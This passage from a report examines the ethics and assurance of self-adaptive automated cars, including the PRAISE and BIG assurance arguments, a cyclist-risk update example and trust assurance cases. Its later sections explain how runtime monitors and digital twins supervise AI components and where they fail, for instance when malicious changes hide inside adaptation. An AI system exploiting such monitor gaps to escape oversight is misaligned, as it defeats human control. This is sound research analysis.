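A car could meet every reliance requirement in the previous section and still treat some people unfairly. Version 8 might stay within its stopping limit on every journey and still protect the people inside the car by putting those outside it at greater risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the risk, who benefits, whether they agreed, and who is accountable for the result. These questions arise for any automated car, but they become harder when the car's behaviour changes after people have answered them.

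### What a change adds

The TAS Functionality Node's *Ethics*, a statement by a research group at the University of Bristol, explains why change is a problem for consent. People accept a technology because they know what it is for and have seen how reliably it works. Most do not know how it works, so they assume it will keep working as it has, and they also trust the companies that make and sell it. A system that changes its function undermines that assumption. The car's owner agreed at most to version 7 and to receiving updates, while a cyclist on the same road agreed to neither. An authority accepted the risk on the cyclist's behalf, based on evidence about version 7.

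Responsibility is also spread over several parties. The supplier trained version 8, the car maker wrote the rule for accepting updates, and the owner left updates switched on. After an accident, each of them can blame the others or the adaptation controller. In a paper summarised by the TAS Functionality Node, Helen Smith and colleagues warn that calling a system autonomous encourages this, because it suggests the system is a moral agent. Nobody can fine a computer or send it to prison, so responsibility has to stay with the people who design, develop and operate it.

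For *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, Sheir, Manzini and colleagues (2024) interviewed developers, users and others about drones, soft robotic grippers and swarms of small robots whose functions evolve. Participants cared most that developers could be held accountable. One said he would happily leave his coat with a robotic cloakroom if its operator promised to replace a lost coat within ten days, since he would then be trusting the operator and not the robots. A promise of compensation may be enough for a lost coat, but it is not enough when a system could seriously injure someone. Several developers wanted to limit their own responsibility to the conditions they had tested, which is reasonable for each of them but leaves nobody responsible for what happens in untested conditions. Most participants were men, and the researchers found many of them through professional contacts, so the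 interviews show how some people reason but not how common their views are.

*Ethics of trustworthiness in autonomous systems* (2023) is a scoping review of the literature on what it calls adaptive autonomous systems with evolving functionality. It identifies two main problems: such systems cannot be explained, and their behaviour fluctuates. Either problem would be easier to manage alone. If version 8 were opaque but never changed, drivers and assessors could learn over the years how it behaves, and if it changed often but was easy to explain, the supplier could tell them what was new.

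According to the review, the literature favours "ethics by design", with enforceable standards backed by regulation. But *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) points out that an unknown situation may require an ethical choice that nobody foresaw, leaving the system without human guidance. It recommends that researchers work out how to encode ethical rules before they enable systems to run themselves in all circumstances.

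### Ethics as an assurance case

Between 2014 and 2019, companies, governments and other bodies published well over 80 major sets of ethical principles for AI. These sets largely agree, but telling an engineer that a system must be fair gives no more guidance than saying it must be trusted. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts ethical principles into a form that safety engineers already use, the assurance case. Its pattern, PRAISE, is a template whose top claim is that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context.

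PRAISE has four main principles, which come from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: using the system should benefit the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: it should not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: people should remain able to live and act by their own reasons.
- Justice: the balance of benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy should be equitable across everyone affected.

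Transparency supports the other four principles. Porter and colleagues call the set the "4+1" ethical principles, after the 4+1 principles of software safety, but the principles themselves are different. Safety falls mostly under non-maleficence, so in this scheme a safety case covers one part of an ethics case.

The top claim depends on the definition of "ethically acceptable". Under PRAISE, a use is acceptable if no one affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. This definition comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, particularly the work of T. M. Scanlon, who asks which arrangements people could justify to each other. The rejection must be reasonable because someone can object to any decision. A resident could not reasonably reject the plan because they dislike the colour of the taxis, but they could if they carried most of the danger so that others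 could save five minutes.

Porter and colleagues discuss Munn, who argues that ethical principles for AI are meaningless because their terms are vague and conflict with one another, that they are isolated from engineering practice, and that they are toothless because nobody enforces them. An assurance case helps with the first two problems because it makes engineers define their terms and attach evidence to claims. It does nothing about the lack of enforcement unless a regulator demands the case and is willing to reject a bad one.

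### From the top claim to evidence

Porter and colleagues illustrate PRAISE with an imaginary service of driverless taxis that carry passengers from a city's main railway station to places in an area five miles wide. The case first describes the service, the vehicles, the traffic and the local population. It then covers the benefits, harms and limits on autonomy for each group, and compares them under the principle of justice.

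The claim that the taxis make the streets safer for pedestrians is part of the beneficence argument. Supporting it requires classifying the benefit, here as safety, then showing how likely it is and how much it matters to pedestrians. Tests before deployment can provide evidence of the likelihood, and asking pedestrians may show how much they value the benefit. There must also be a plan to monitor the benefit for as long as the service runs, because otherwise a promised benefit that never arrives would continue to count in the taxis' favour.

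The non-maleficence argument has the same structure, with severity in place of significance. One hazard is that the taxis detect some pedestrians less well than others because the training data did not represent the people who live in the area. Someone again has to estimate the hazard's likelihood and severity, reduce it as far as possible, and keep monitoring it. Engineers have well-tried methods for injuries, but Porter and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to measure harms such as anxiety, loss of privacy or economic exclusion, or how much of them would be tolerable.

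There are two kinds of limits on autonomy. Some concern people's control over their own decisions, which a taxi would reduce by deceiving them, nudging them, or acting on considerations they would not endorse. For instance, a woman travelling alone at night might not want the taxi to stop for a drunken stag party, however efficient it is to fill the seats. People should also be able to consent or opt out, and where this is impractical, a trustworthy regulator may consent for them. Other limits concern physical control. If a taxi malfunctions, people nearby should be able to stop it or get out of its way, and it should stop safely by itself when they cannot.

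All this goes into three tables, for benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy. Part of the first two might look like this for the taxi service:

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier, cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, cameras that film them, poorer detection of some groups |
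| Human taxi drivers | None, unless someone compensates them | Loss of work |
| Workers who build the system | Income | Exploitation in the supply chain |
| Developer and operator | Revenue | Financial, legal and reputational damage |

The comparison between groups begins by ruling out certain combinations, an idea that Porter and colleagues take from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. No group may bear only risk. A group that bears risk for very little benefit must receive more benefit or other compensation. Nobody who bears risk may also have their autonomy unduly limited. As the table stands, the human taxi drivers fail this test, so the operator would have to offer them something like retraining or new jobs. If the operator cannot remove a forbidden combination, it should not deploy the service, however large the total benefit.

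The operator must then check that the service does not entrench existing inequalities. It might be convenient for most passengers but unusable for some disabled people, or it might leave poorer residents with a longer walk to affordable transport. A group average would hide both problems, so the operator has to examine how the service affects different people within each group.

What remains goes to a panel of specialists and affected people, or representatives they trust. The panel uses a procedure called reflective equilibrium, most closely associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Its members move back and forth between their judgements about particular cases, general ethical principles, and technical, legal and financial facts, adjusting the plan until all of them can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. In the taxi example, they might agree on condition that the council publishes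 air quality data and reconsiders the service if pollution exceeds an agreed limit. Porter and colleagues want vulnerable groups to be adequately represented and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion from turning into a contest between interests. This is sensible, but a panel can fail to agree, and it is unclear what should happen then.

Transparency means that the people who have to judge a system get information that is sufficient, true, relevant and understandable. They need to know about decisions, such as why the developer chose a particular set of training data, and about how the system produces its outputs.

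PRAISE leaves out responsibility, which Porter and colleagues want to handle in a separate argument. That is a considerable omission for a self-adaptive car, because change makes problems of responsibility worse. Timing is also a difficulty. Several claims in PRAISE require monitoring, and Porter and colleagues expect the evidence on likelihood to need updating when the context changes materially. But a panel cannot meet every time a car downloads an update, so somebody has to decide beforehand which changes are large enough to reopen the case.

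### Connecting ethical and technical claims

An ethics case would be of little use if it were kept separate from the safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that connects them. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the case weighs safety against other values such as privacy and equity, links social and ethical claims to technical ones, and builds on established safety practice.

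The structure contains an ethics argument based on PRAISE and a system safety argument about the whole car, including its hazards, backups, monitors and human oversight. Further arguments cover the AI models inside the system. A model trained for one purpose, such as recognising pedestrians, needs a justification of its training data, test data and performance measures. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, also needs evidence about its capabilities and safeguards, because its developers did not build it for any particular system.

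Habli and colleagues illustrate the connections with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors know that recommending a drug that raises blood pressure would be harmful if the patient's blood pressure is already high. Developers can turn that clinical claim into a technical objective by penalising the model during training when it makes such recommendations. In the car, the claim that cyclists face no unjustified risk would lead to a limit on the car's speed when it passes them. That limit would lead to a requirement on how early the model must detect a cyclist at dusk, which would in turn require a test set with enough cyclists at dusk.

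For a car that receives updates, these links are most useful in the opposite direction, from a requirement to the ethical claim it supports. Suppose version 8 detects cyclists half a second later than version 7. An engineer who looks only at the model's average accuracy may not think this important. If the case links the detection requirement to the claim about cyclists, she can see that the update has weakened an ethical claim and that someone must recheck the risk table. She cannot tell from the links whether the new risk is fair, and they help only if someone has already drawn them.

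The BIG argument also shares the weaknesses of safety cases. Habli and colleagues themselves report critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork. This danger seems greater for ethics, where much of the evidence consists of consultation, which can easily be reduced to holding meetings and recording attendance.

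PRAISE has been tried on at least one real system. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied it to Dora, an AI voice agent in telemedicine. Their interim findings include some positive ethical effects but, more interestingly, also risks they had not expected to the frontline clinician, particularly to the clinician's autonomy. They made these risks a priority for further evaluation. They also report that the pattern helped them start working out adjustments that could reduce disparities between the groups.

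Other methods could easily miss this, because an evaluation of a medical system tends to concentrate on patients, and an evaluation of a car on the people it might hit. The driver or remote operator who has to supervise the car is the equivalent of the clinician. Porter and colleagues warn that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for things they had little control over. An update that hands control back to the driver more often, and at worse moments, would put her in this position even if injuries fell.

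Porter and colleagues named three signs that PRAISE works: people can carry it out, it reveals issues that other methods would not clearly show, and it leads to practical changes that make the outcome more equitable. The Dora study provides some evidence of the first two and a beginning of the third. However, several of PRAISE's developers also carried out the study, and one interim case cannot show that teams without them would find as much. Finding a neglected group before deployment also does not show that the case would still hold after an update.

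### Judging the ethics during operation

Another approach is for an AI-controlled system to evaluate an intended action by simulating it first, as Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur propose in *Towards Trusting the Ethical Evolution of Autonomous Dynamic Ecosystems*. The system runs simplified models of itself and of the people and machines around it, and checks whether its ethical principle still holds in the predicted situation. If the action would work against a goal, the platform flags an "anti-goal" and corrects the decision in the virtual environment before the system acts.

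They want a system to do more than avoid harm. It should also act to prevent dangers outside its normal task, which they call artificial altruistic behaviour. Their example is a smart home, connected to the electricity grid, that predicts a danger to a blind person and acts to prevent it. A car might similarly position itself to shield a fallen cyclist from the traffic behind, without being instructed to and even though this would delay its passengers.

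A fixed ethical principle, whether chosen by designers or learned from examples of human moral judgements, may fail in circumstances that the designers or the examples did not cover. Cioroaica and colleagues therefore want the system to retest its principle whenever the problem or its parameters change. They also reject ordinary human behaviour as the standard for a machine, because people are less tolerant of errors by machines than of errors by other people.

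The system must first recognise that a situation has an ethical side. Its models must then predict the behaviour of people nearby early enough for the system to act. The principle must be correct, and precise enough for a program to check. The corrected action must also be safer than the original, which it may not be if a car brakes hard to avoid a cyclist while a lorry is following close behind. Cioroaica and colleagues list several of these difficulties as open challenges, including recognising ethically relevant situations and perceiving risk in a new context. Their paper presents a vision and a platform concept but reports no experiment.

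*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adopts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the non-negotiable constraints set by law, regulation and safety, and soft ethics, the choices that remain within those constraints. Its example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules limit where the drone may fly. Within those limits, flying more often produces better data but disturbs more wildlife and intrudes more on people living nearby. The right balance may differ between a nature reserve and a suburb, or between seasons.

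Autili and colleagues argue that a system should treat such preferences as requirements it can update and negotiate while running. Designers would then specify how the system collects preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the hard constraints, rather than the preferences themselves. Autili and colleagues offer a research agenda but no concrete solution. Their questions include what evidence would allow someone to audit these decisions afterwards, and how to include affected people who cannot take part in the negotiation.

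Negotiation with the car works best where little is at stake. Passengers can negotiate how gently it accelerates or how much data it sends home. A cyclist the car is about to overtake cannot negotiate, and her safety would be a poor subject for bargaining even if she could. Hard constraints are the alternative, but they rarely settle every question about risk. For example, a rule may limit the total number of injuries without specifying how they are distributed among different groups.

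### An update that is worse for cyclists

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of 50,000 cars running version 7 injures 80 people in cars and 20 cyclists a year. Version 7 brakes sharply whenever it detects a possible cyclist ahead, and other cars sometimes hit the braking car from behind. Version 8 waits for stronger evidence before braking. The fleet then injures 50 people in cars and 32 cyclists a year, so the total falls from 100 to 82 while injuries to cyclists rise by 60%.

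A consequentialist standard judges a decision by its results. If the result that counts is the number of injuries, version 8 is better, because keeping version 7 means accepting 18 avoidable injuries a year. This is a serious argument, since the people who would suffer those injuries are as real as the cyclists. But a consequentialist also has to decide what to count. Version 8 causes 30 fewer injuries a year in cars and 12 more to cyclists, so it is better only if an injury to a cyclist is on average less than 2.5 times as bad as one in a car. If 10% of the injuries in cars and 40% of those to cyclists are serious, version 7 causes 16 serious injuries a year and version 8 almost 18, so a consequentialist who counts only serious injuries would keep version 7.

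A deontological standard judges a decision by duties and rights, so a better total does not by itself justify it. The most natural deontological verdict is against version 8, because the cyclists did not agree to the extra risk and gain nothing from it, and the supplier already protected them better in version 7. Some deontologists could still accept the update, because nobody intends to hurt the cyclists and hurting them is not how version 8 protects people in cars, who would be just as safe with no cyclists on the road. Version 8 may pass if the only duty is never to use people as a means, but it fails if there is also a duty not to withdraw protection from people in order to benefit others. A ban on raising anybody's risk at all would be too strict, since almost every update makes some situation slightly worse for someone.

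Autili and colleagues mention both theories among those that a system could follow, and note that uncertainty about them makes it hard to choose one. PRAISE avoids that choice by testing whether the affected people could reasonably reject a decision, but here the result depends on what version 8 is compared with. If human drivers would have injured 60 cyclists over the same distance, cyclists are still much better off with version 8 than with no automated cars. They therefore don't bear only risk, and the decision to deploy the cars passes the test. Compared with version 7, though, they do bear only risk, so the update fails the test.

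Both comparisons are legitimate, but an ethics case for a self-adaptive system needs the second as well as the first. Otherwise, the car maker could gradually erode the cyclists' original benefit. Three updates like this one would raise cyclist injuries from 20 to 56, and after each one the car maker could correctly report that cyclists were safer than with human drivers.

A panel like the one Porter and colleagues propose would probably look for another option. Suppose the supplier can make version 8 slow down gently when it suspects a cyclist, and that this modified version injures 70 people in cars and 20 cyclists. No group is then worse off than with version 7, so the deontological objection no longer applies. But the total is 90 injuries, so a consequentialist who counts all injuries equally would still prefer the original version 8, with 82. Under the earlier assumption about severity,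 the modified version causes 15 serious injuries, the fewest of the three. It seems the best choice, but someone who thinks all injuries should count the same could reject it without miscalculating.

Simulation inside the car would be little help with this decision. The fleet makes about 36 million journeys a year at two per car per day, so 12 extra injuries amount to one in about three million journeys. A car that simulates its next manoeuvre might well detect that it is about to pass a cyclist too closely, and slow down. But no single manoeuvre shows that version 8 as a whole moves risk from one group to another, so only somebody with data from the whole fleet could see it.

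People therefore have to decide how much an update may shift risk between groups before the car receives it. The adaptation controller can apply their decision, for example by refusing any version whose test report shows a higher estimated risk for cyclists or pedestrians, unless a named person has approved it. Injury counts would arrive too late for such a report and would be too small to compare risk reliably. Even after a full year with each version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 20 and 32 more than one time in ten. The supplier would have to compare much more frequent events, such as close passes and late braking near cyclists, and show that these events predict injuries.

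## What is a trust assurance case?

The safety case covers version 8's stopping limit, the reliance requirements state who may depend on version 8 and when, and an ethics case would cover how it shares out risk. In *Towards the Concept of Trust Assurance Case*, Cioroaica, Buhnova and colleagues (2022) propose a single structure, the trust assurance case, for the technical and ethical claims about a self-adaptive safety-critical system. In 2023 they presented a four-page workshop version for robots, which sets out six principles, an architecture and a plan for a prototype.

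An AI component that improves itself during operation may respond to the same situation differently from one month to the next. This adaptability makes the component more useful, but Cioroaica and colleagues warn that it also makes malicious behaviour easy to hide. If version 8 brakes later at a junction than version 7 did, the change could be an improvement, a defect or sabotage, and an observer who sees only the later braking can't tell which. Cioroaica and colleagues offer principles rather than another formula for calculating trust, because each new insight into trust makes the existing formulas obsolete. The principles leave engineers free to choose the techniques.

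### What changes from the safety case

A trust assurance case keeps the basic form of a safety case. Cioroaica and colleagues start from this form because evidence reduces people's fear of the unknown, because safety assessment, like trust, already involves subjective judgement, and because the rigour of a safety case can guide the engineers who build the system.

Engineers collect the evidence for a safety case mostly during development, but software computes the evidence for a trust assurance case during operation, for the particular situation the system is facing. For version 8, the evidence might be a simulation, run tonight, of how it would drive the owner's usual route in the rain that is forecast for the morning. Human observers then judge the system's behaviour in "evaluation scenes", each showing it in one set of circumstances.

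They judge the observed goal. Cioroaica and colleagues take a goal to be an objective that someone has accepted and that the parts of the system fulfil. An observed goal is one that shows in the system's behaviour. If version 8 regularly takes bends faster when the car is running late, punctuality is one of its observed goals, regardless of what the supplier wrote in the release notes. Goals also connect the technical and ethical levels of the case. An ethics panel can discuss whether a car should put a cyclist at risk to be punctual, but it can do little with a stream of commanded speeds. In *Goals within Trust-based Digital Ecosystems*, Cioroaica, Purohit and colleagues explain that evidence from operation matters because systems that cooperate may also compete with, or even attack, each other, so they need strong guarantees about their partners.

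Goals are harder to observe than speeds. If version 8 slows down outside every school on the test routes, it may be reacting to the children or to the school symbols on the map. The recordings fit both explanations, but a car that relies on the symbols would probably not slow down outside a new school that isn't on the map yet. Someone has to think of that difference and test version 8 in a scene with an unmapped school to find out which explanation is right.

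Cioroaica and colleagues call the safety case a static tool that works with textual descriptions. This describes common practice fairly well, but researchers had already worked on cases that change with the system. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) presents ENTRUST, a method in which engineers partly complete the case at design time and leave the rest for operation. ENTRUST concentrates on the adaptation controller and assumes that the controlled system is correct. A trust assurance case instead addresses an AI component that may itself be wrong or malicious, which is the more original part of the proposal.

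### The six principles

Cioroaica and colleagues hold that a system ultimately gains trust through human supervision, so the supervisor should be able to see the arguments for a change in behaviour. They propose presenting these arguments as images, because people are visual beings, and creating the images with a 3D game engine such as Unity. For example, a supervisor might watch versions 7 and 8 of a system take the same wet bend side by side, with the speed displayed above each car.

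Moral considerations need a frame, because moral views differ and nobody can judge a machine's morality in general. The supervisor would define the frame in a tool such as Google's Blockly, where people build programs by joining graphical blocks. She would lay out the logic of a situation and set how far the behaviour may deviate, for instance that the car should leave a cyclist 1.5 metres and never less than 1.4. A stated frame should also allow a system's moral reputation to transfer from one society to another, because the second society can see the assumptions under which the system earned it.

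A trust assurance case also needs to show the technical context, since people easily assume that trust earned in one setting applies everywhere. The 3D engine would load a scene with the relevant roads, weather and traffic, and a screen would show the supervisor the technical conditions. When the context changes, the system's reputation has to change according to how compatible the old and new communities are. This resembles the operating conditions in a safety case but is more permissive. A safety case for roads without ice provides no support for driving on ice, whereas a reputation score reduced by 20% for a Norwegian winter may still look good.

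A supervisor needs an expectation of what the AI component should do in order to object to what it does. The fourth principle therefore calls for goal prediction. Cioroaica and colleagues would predict goals by running simplified models of the component together with models of its surroundings. These simulations produce ranges of valid values, and a person or a trusted monitor compares the component's actual behaviour with those ranges. *Predictive Simulation within the Process of Building Trust* (2022) proposes a testbed of this kind for black-box components, so that components whose behaviour may be malicious do not have to run in the real system first.

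Control through simplicity requires a simpler, highly trusted mechanism that is ready to take over when the AI component is not trusted. Cioroaica and colleagues base this on the idea, drawn from Partha Dasgupta's work, that people let others whom they do not fully understand hold power over them if they believe they can take that power away. In the planned prototype, the human observer can trigger the fallback controller herself.

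Finally, the case needs acceptance criteria, because absolute trust is impossible. The criteria specify what a component must achieve but not how, so a supplier can change the technology and a standard can refer to the criteria without prescribing one. Cioroaica and colleagues would write them as contracts between components, similar to conditional safety certificates, with demands and guarantees given as ranges of values. For example, version 8 might guarantee to stay within the stopping limit as long as the brakes guarantee a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared.

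### From a scene to a decision

The architecture implements these principles as software components. Suppose the car evaluates version 8 in a scene with a wet country road at dusk and a cyclist beyond the next bend. The scene combines context models of the road, the weather and the cyclist. A system model represents the car, and because this model contains an AI component, it must also contain a monitor.

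Suppose version 8 is predicted to enter the bend at 55 to 60 km/h. The monitor compares this predicted goal with the speed that version 8 commands. If version 8 commands 68 km/h, the monitor reports the deviation to decision control, which decides whether to trigger the fallback controller (called "automated control" in the architecture). Engineers can set thresholds for technical goals in this way. The human evaluation depends on users' expectations and moral judgements, and the AI component stays in control only while it satisfies both. The architecture then expresses the results of both evaluations as reputation scores.

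The two evaluations run at very different speeds. A monitor can react within milliseconds, but a passenger who thinks the car passed the cyclist too closely can object only afterwards. People therefore have to make moral judgements before the drive, from scenes, or after it, when their judgements can affect only later drives. Cioroaica and colleagues do not address this difference in timing, although it determines how much of the moral evaluation can take place during operation.

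At first, a person supervises both the moral decisions and the technical performance. Trusted monitors then gradually take over the technical supervision, while a person supervises the moral decisions for longer. The idea goes back to *Building trust in the untrustable* (Cioroaica, Buhnova and colleagues, 2020), which describes a method for automated driving. The method uses the psychology of habit formation and has software agents replace human actions step by step, so that both the person and the system build up trust. Cioroaica's slides *Trusting the Untrustable* (2020) illustrate it with a system of four functions that software agents take over one at a time. In a car, an agent might first keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead on motorways, and choose the speed on country roads only after the driver has got used to this.

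This works best if the agents stay the same while people get used to them. Suppose a person must supervise a version for three months before a monitor may replace her, and the supplier releases a new version every month. If the three months start again with each version, the monitor never takes over. If they do not, a monitor may take over version 8 because someone spent three months supervising earlier versions. The 2023 paper gives no criterion for when a monitor may take over, or for how large a change must be to bring the human supervisor back.

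### A short case for version 8

The table below shows roughly how each principle applies to the overnight update, using invented figures. The last column is a rough judgement of whether assessors have an accepted way to decide if the evidence is good enough.

| Principle | Claim | Evidence | Accepted way to judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible arguments | Supervisors understand where version 8 drives differently from version 7, including where it drives worse. | After watching the scenes, supervisors predict version 8's speed on 20 other bends. | No. There is no agreed pass mark. |
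| Framed moral considerations | Version 8 treats cyclists acceptably when it passes them. | In 500 simulated passes, it always leaves the 1.5 metres that a panel including cyclists approved. | For the distance, yes. For whether the panel's approval settles the moral question, no. |
| Framed technical context | The evidence covers the roads on which version 8 will drive: marked, dry or wet, without snow or ice, up to 110 km/h. | A comparison of the conditions in each test with the car's operating conditions. | Largely yes. |
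| Goal prediction | The predicted speed is within 3 km/h of the speed that version 8 commands. | A comparison of the two on 10,000 recorded journeys. | No. There is no agreed accuracy, or agreed range of situations. |
| Control through simplicity | The fallback controller takes over within half a second and slows the car safely. | Timed handovers at different speeds, on straight roads and in bends. | For the timing, yes. For safety in dense traffic, only partly. |
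| Framed acceptance criteria | Version 8 keeps control only while it stays within its written limits. | Tests in which engineers make the component break each limit in turn. | For the tests, yes. For whether the limits are strict enough, no. |

The three entries with the best evidence, on context, fallback and limits, would appear in a good safety case anyway. The trust assurance case mainly adds the other three, for which an assessor would have to invent the standard of proof. She could still use the evidence. For example, supervisors who predict 5 of the 20 speeds correctly have clearly not understood version 8, even if nobody knows whether 16 correct predictions would be enough.

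The claims also depend on each other more than they appear to in the table. If the 500 passes and the scenes use a simplified model of version 8, they show how the model treats cyclists, not necessarily how version 8 does. An error in the model would then undermine the moral claim, the supervisors' understanding and the prediction, so the fourth row is the one to check first.

### What "sustainable evolution" could mean

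The abstracts of both versions promise a "trustworthy sustainable evolution" of AI-controlled systems, but the 2023 paper never defines the phrase. "Sustainable" seems to describe trust that lasts while software takes over more and more of the system. The 2023 paper uses the phrase "sustainable human trust" when it explains why supervision should start with people, and Cioroaica's 2020 slides use the heading "Sustainable Trust" for the step-by-step replacement of functions. An environmental meaning is less likely because none of the six principles concerns the environment, although both abstracts mention that AI can help to protect environmental resources.

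This is too weak a goal for engineers, because the owner can easily keep trusting the car after an update makes it worse. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) notes similar vagueness in recent work on the safety of self-adaptive systems, which had not yet defined safety concretely, and bases its own taxonomy on assurance cases. This suggests a more useful reading, in which evolution is sustainable if the system can keep changing and, after each change, evidence that applies to the new version still supports the claims that justify relying on it. This reading also needs a fixed minimum standard, because if each monthly update were allowed to exceed the stopping limit 10% more often than the last, the rate could triple within a year.

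### Earlier trust cases

Trust cases are much older than this proposal. *An Approach to Trust Case Development* (Górski, Jarzębowicz and colleagues, 2003) describes one built for DRIVE, a computer system that tracks drugs from the manufacturer to the hospital bedside. Patients wear coded wristbands and the drugs carry coded labels, which helps nurses avoid giving someone the wrong drug. A pilot version was running in Milan.

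The top claim was that DRIVE is trustworthy in its intended context. Górski and colleagues supported it with claims about patient safety, the privacy of patients and staff, accountability for actions that affect patients' health, and the reliability of the protective functions. Because these properties can conflict, they added a claim that all of them are consistent with each other. For example, strict access control protects a patient's privacy but may keep a doctor from the patient's records in an emergency. Cioroaica and colleagues have no principle about consistency, although version 8 could easily need one, because a car that records every close pass to protect cyclists also films them, which could conflict with their privacy.

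The finished case had 97 claims and rested on 234 facts and 121 assumptions. Having so many assumptions weakens the evidence, but the method lists them, so an assessor can see exactly where the argument could fail. The team assumed, for example, that the hospital's staff are fully qualified and mean well, since the software cannot generally stop a doctor who deliberately prescribes the wrong drug. Other assumptions concerned the reliability of individual components, for which the team had no access to evidence. The work started late in the project, so it had little influence on the design. It also left out installation and maintenance. Updates usually happen during maintenance, so this trust case offers little help with version 8.

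Górski's group developed the approach further. *Representing and appraising Toulmin model arguments in trust cases* (Górski, Cyra and colleagues, 2008) lists several projects that used it, mostly in healthcare. *Using evidence based arguments to support dependability assurance* describes experience with NOR-STA, a commercially deployed tool for such arguments. The 2023 paper on trust assurance cases cites none of this work. One of the 2023 paper's co-authors had also worked on the problem before. Schneider, Becker and Trapp (2011) discussed extending a method for checking safety when systems join together so that it also covers other facets of trust in open adaptive systems.

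A Norwegian project on self-driving buses uses "trust case" to mean something else. In *Trust Case and the Link to Safety Case*, Stålhane and Myklebust want to convince the public, drawing on a survey of 311 passengers and interviews with 18. In their model, trust depends on how well the bus works, whether it meets people's travel needs, how easy it is to use, and how risky people think it is. Their case therefore includes punctuality and wheelchair access as well as the sensors' ability to detect obstacles. It leaves out security because two earlier studies found that security and privacy had no statistically significant effect on trust, and security came up only once in two focus groups. Stålhane and Myklebust found this surprising and planned another survey. These findings may describe passengers accurately, but an attacker can take over a bus whether or not its passengers worry about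 security.

*Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), from research groups at SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, avoids this problem by placing the trust case beside a safety case and a cybersecurity case. The trust case gives laypeople information that the other two leave out. The paper also reports that trust and safety are not correlated. The abstract gives no figures, but if the finding holds, public trust in a vehicle is no evidence that the vehicle is safe. This is a good reason to keep the trust and safety cases separate and to be wary of any score that combines them.

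### Scores, predictors and pictures

In the trust assurance case, the results of the moral and technical evaluations feed into reputation scores, but Cioroaica and colleagues give no formula for calculating these scores. They do not specify whose moral judgements count, on what scale, or how to combine judgements that disagree. These choices can determine which version drives. Suppose version 7 scores 0.80 on technical performance and 0.90 on morality, while version 8 scores 0.95 and 0.40 because supervisors dislike how it treats cyclists. If technical performance has a weight of 80%, version 8 has the higher combined score, 0.84 to 0.82. With equal weights, version 7 has the higher score, 0.85 to 0.675.

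Zabolotnii (2026) argues in *Trust Is Not a Score* that, for AI agents in general, a good total score must never make up for a failed mandatory condition. The architecture can be read as consistent with this rule, since the AI component must meet both technical and user expectations to stay in control. The scores would then only record past performance. But someone who transfers a system's reputation to another country, as the second and third principles allow, would be using the score to make decisions and could easily overlook the individual failures behind it.

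Górski and colleagues' method for appraising trust cases is much more detailed. Experts rate each basic element as acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable, and separately choose one of six levels of confidence. An element with no evidence gets the lowest confidence level whatever its rating, which distinguishes it from one that has performed badly, whereas a reputation of 0.5 could mean either. The method then combines the ratings according to the type of argument. If every premise is necessary, rejecting one defeats the conclusion. The method uses something like a weighted average only when premises complement each other. The ratings are still subjective, but an assessor can see which of them produced the result.

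The predictor needs as much scrutiny as the scores. In their slides for *(Do Not) Trust in Ecosystems*, Cioroaica, Kuhn and Buhnova themselves list two open challenges: building digital twins that represent behaviour accurately, and ensuring that an agent conforms to its twin. A monitor that compares version 8 with its twin detects only differences between them. If the supplier derived both from the same data, with hardly any gentle bends under trees, the twin may predict the same excessive speed that version 8 commands, and the monitor would report no deviation. An independent team could build the twin from other data, but the team would need access to version 8, which the supplier may not want to grant.

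Online learning makes this worse. A component that keeps learning will eventually depart from predictions based on its earlier behaviour. The monitor can't distinguish useful learning from a fault, so it would trigger the fallback controller in either case. If the twin learns along with the component, the false alarms stop, but the twin may adopt the component's faults too. Someone would have to approve each new twin, which brings back the task the monitor was supposed to take over. A frozen version 8 is much easier to handle because an assessor can check its twin once before release.

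Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, requires an assurance argument to be indefeasible, which roughly means that no further information would overturn it. An animation of version 8 on a wet bend cannot meet this requirement by itself, because it is only one example. It may help a supervisor notice an odd manoeuvre that she would miss in a table of speeds, but it does not show her the bends that nobody chose to animate. Smooth graphics can also make a poor model look convincing.

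Cioroaica and colleagues cite a 2017 study, *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, to support visualisation. But an animation could raise a supervisor's trust in version 8 without helping them find its faults. A better experiment would show some supervisors animations and others a plain list of differences between the versions, then ask both groups where version 8 will drive too fast. It should include versions with planted faults, so that the right answer is sometimes to reject the update. If the animations raised people's trust but not the number of faults they found, applying the first principle would do harm.

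Nobody has reported such an experiment for the trust assurance case. The 2023 paper describes a concept, how to implement it and a plan for further work, but it reports no measurements, no completed case for a real system and no trial with supervisors. Members of the same network have since worked on drones. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) addresses drones that have to coordinate their manoeuvres. Lasaris' *Trust Management between Systems*, a research overview from Masaryk University, describes a model that classifies drones in a swarm as trusted or malicious. Researchers tested the model in a delivery system under various attacks. That test provides evidence about one kind of prediction, but not about the moral evaluation or the handover from people to monitors.

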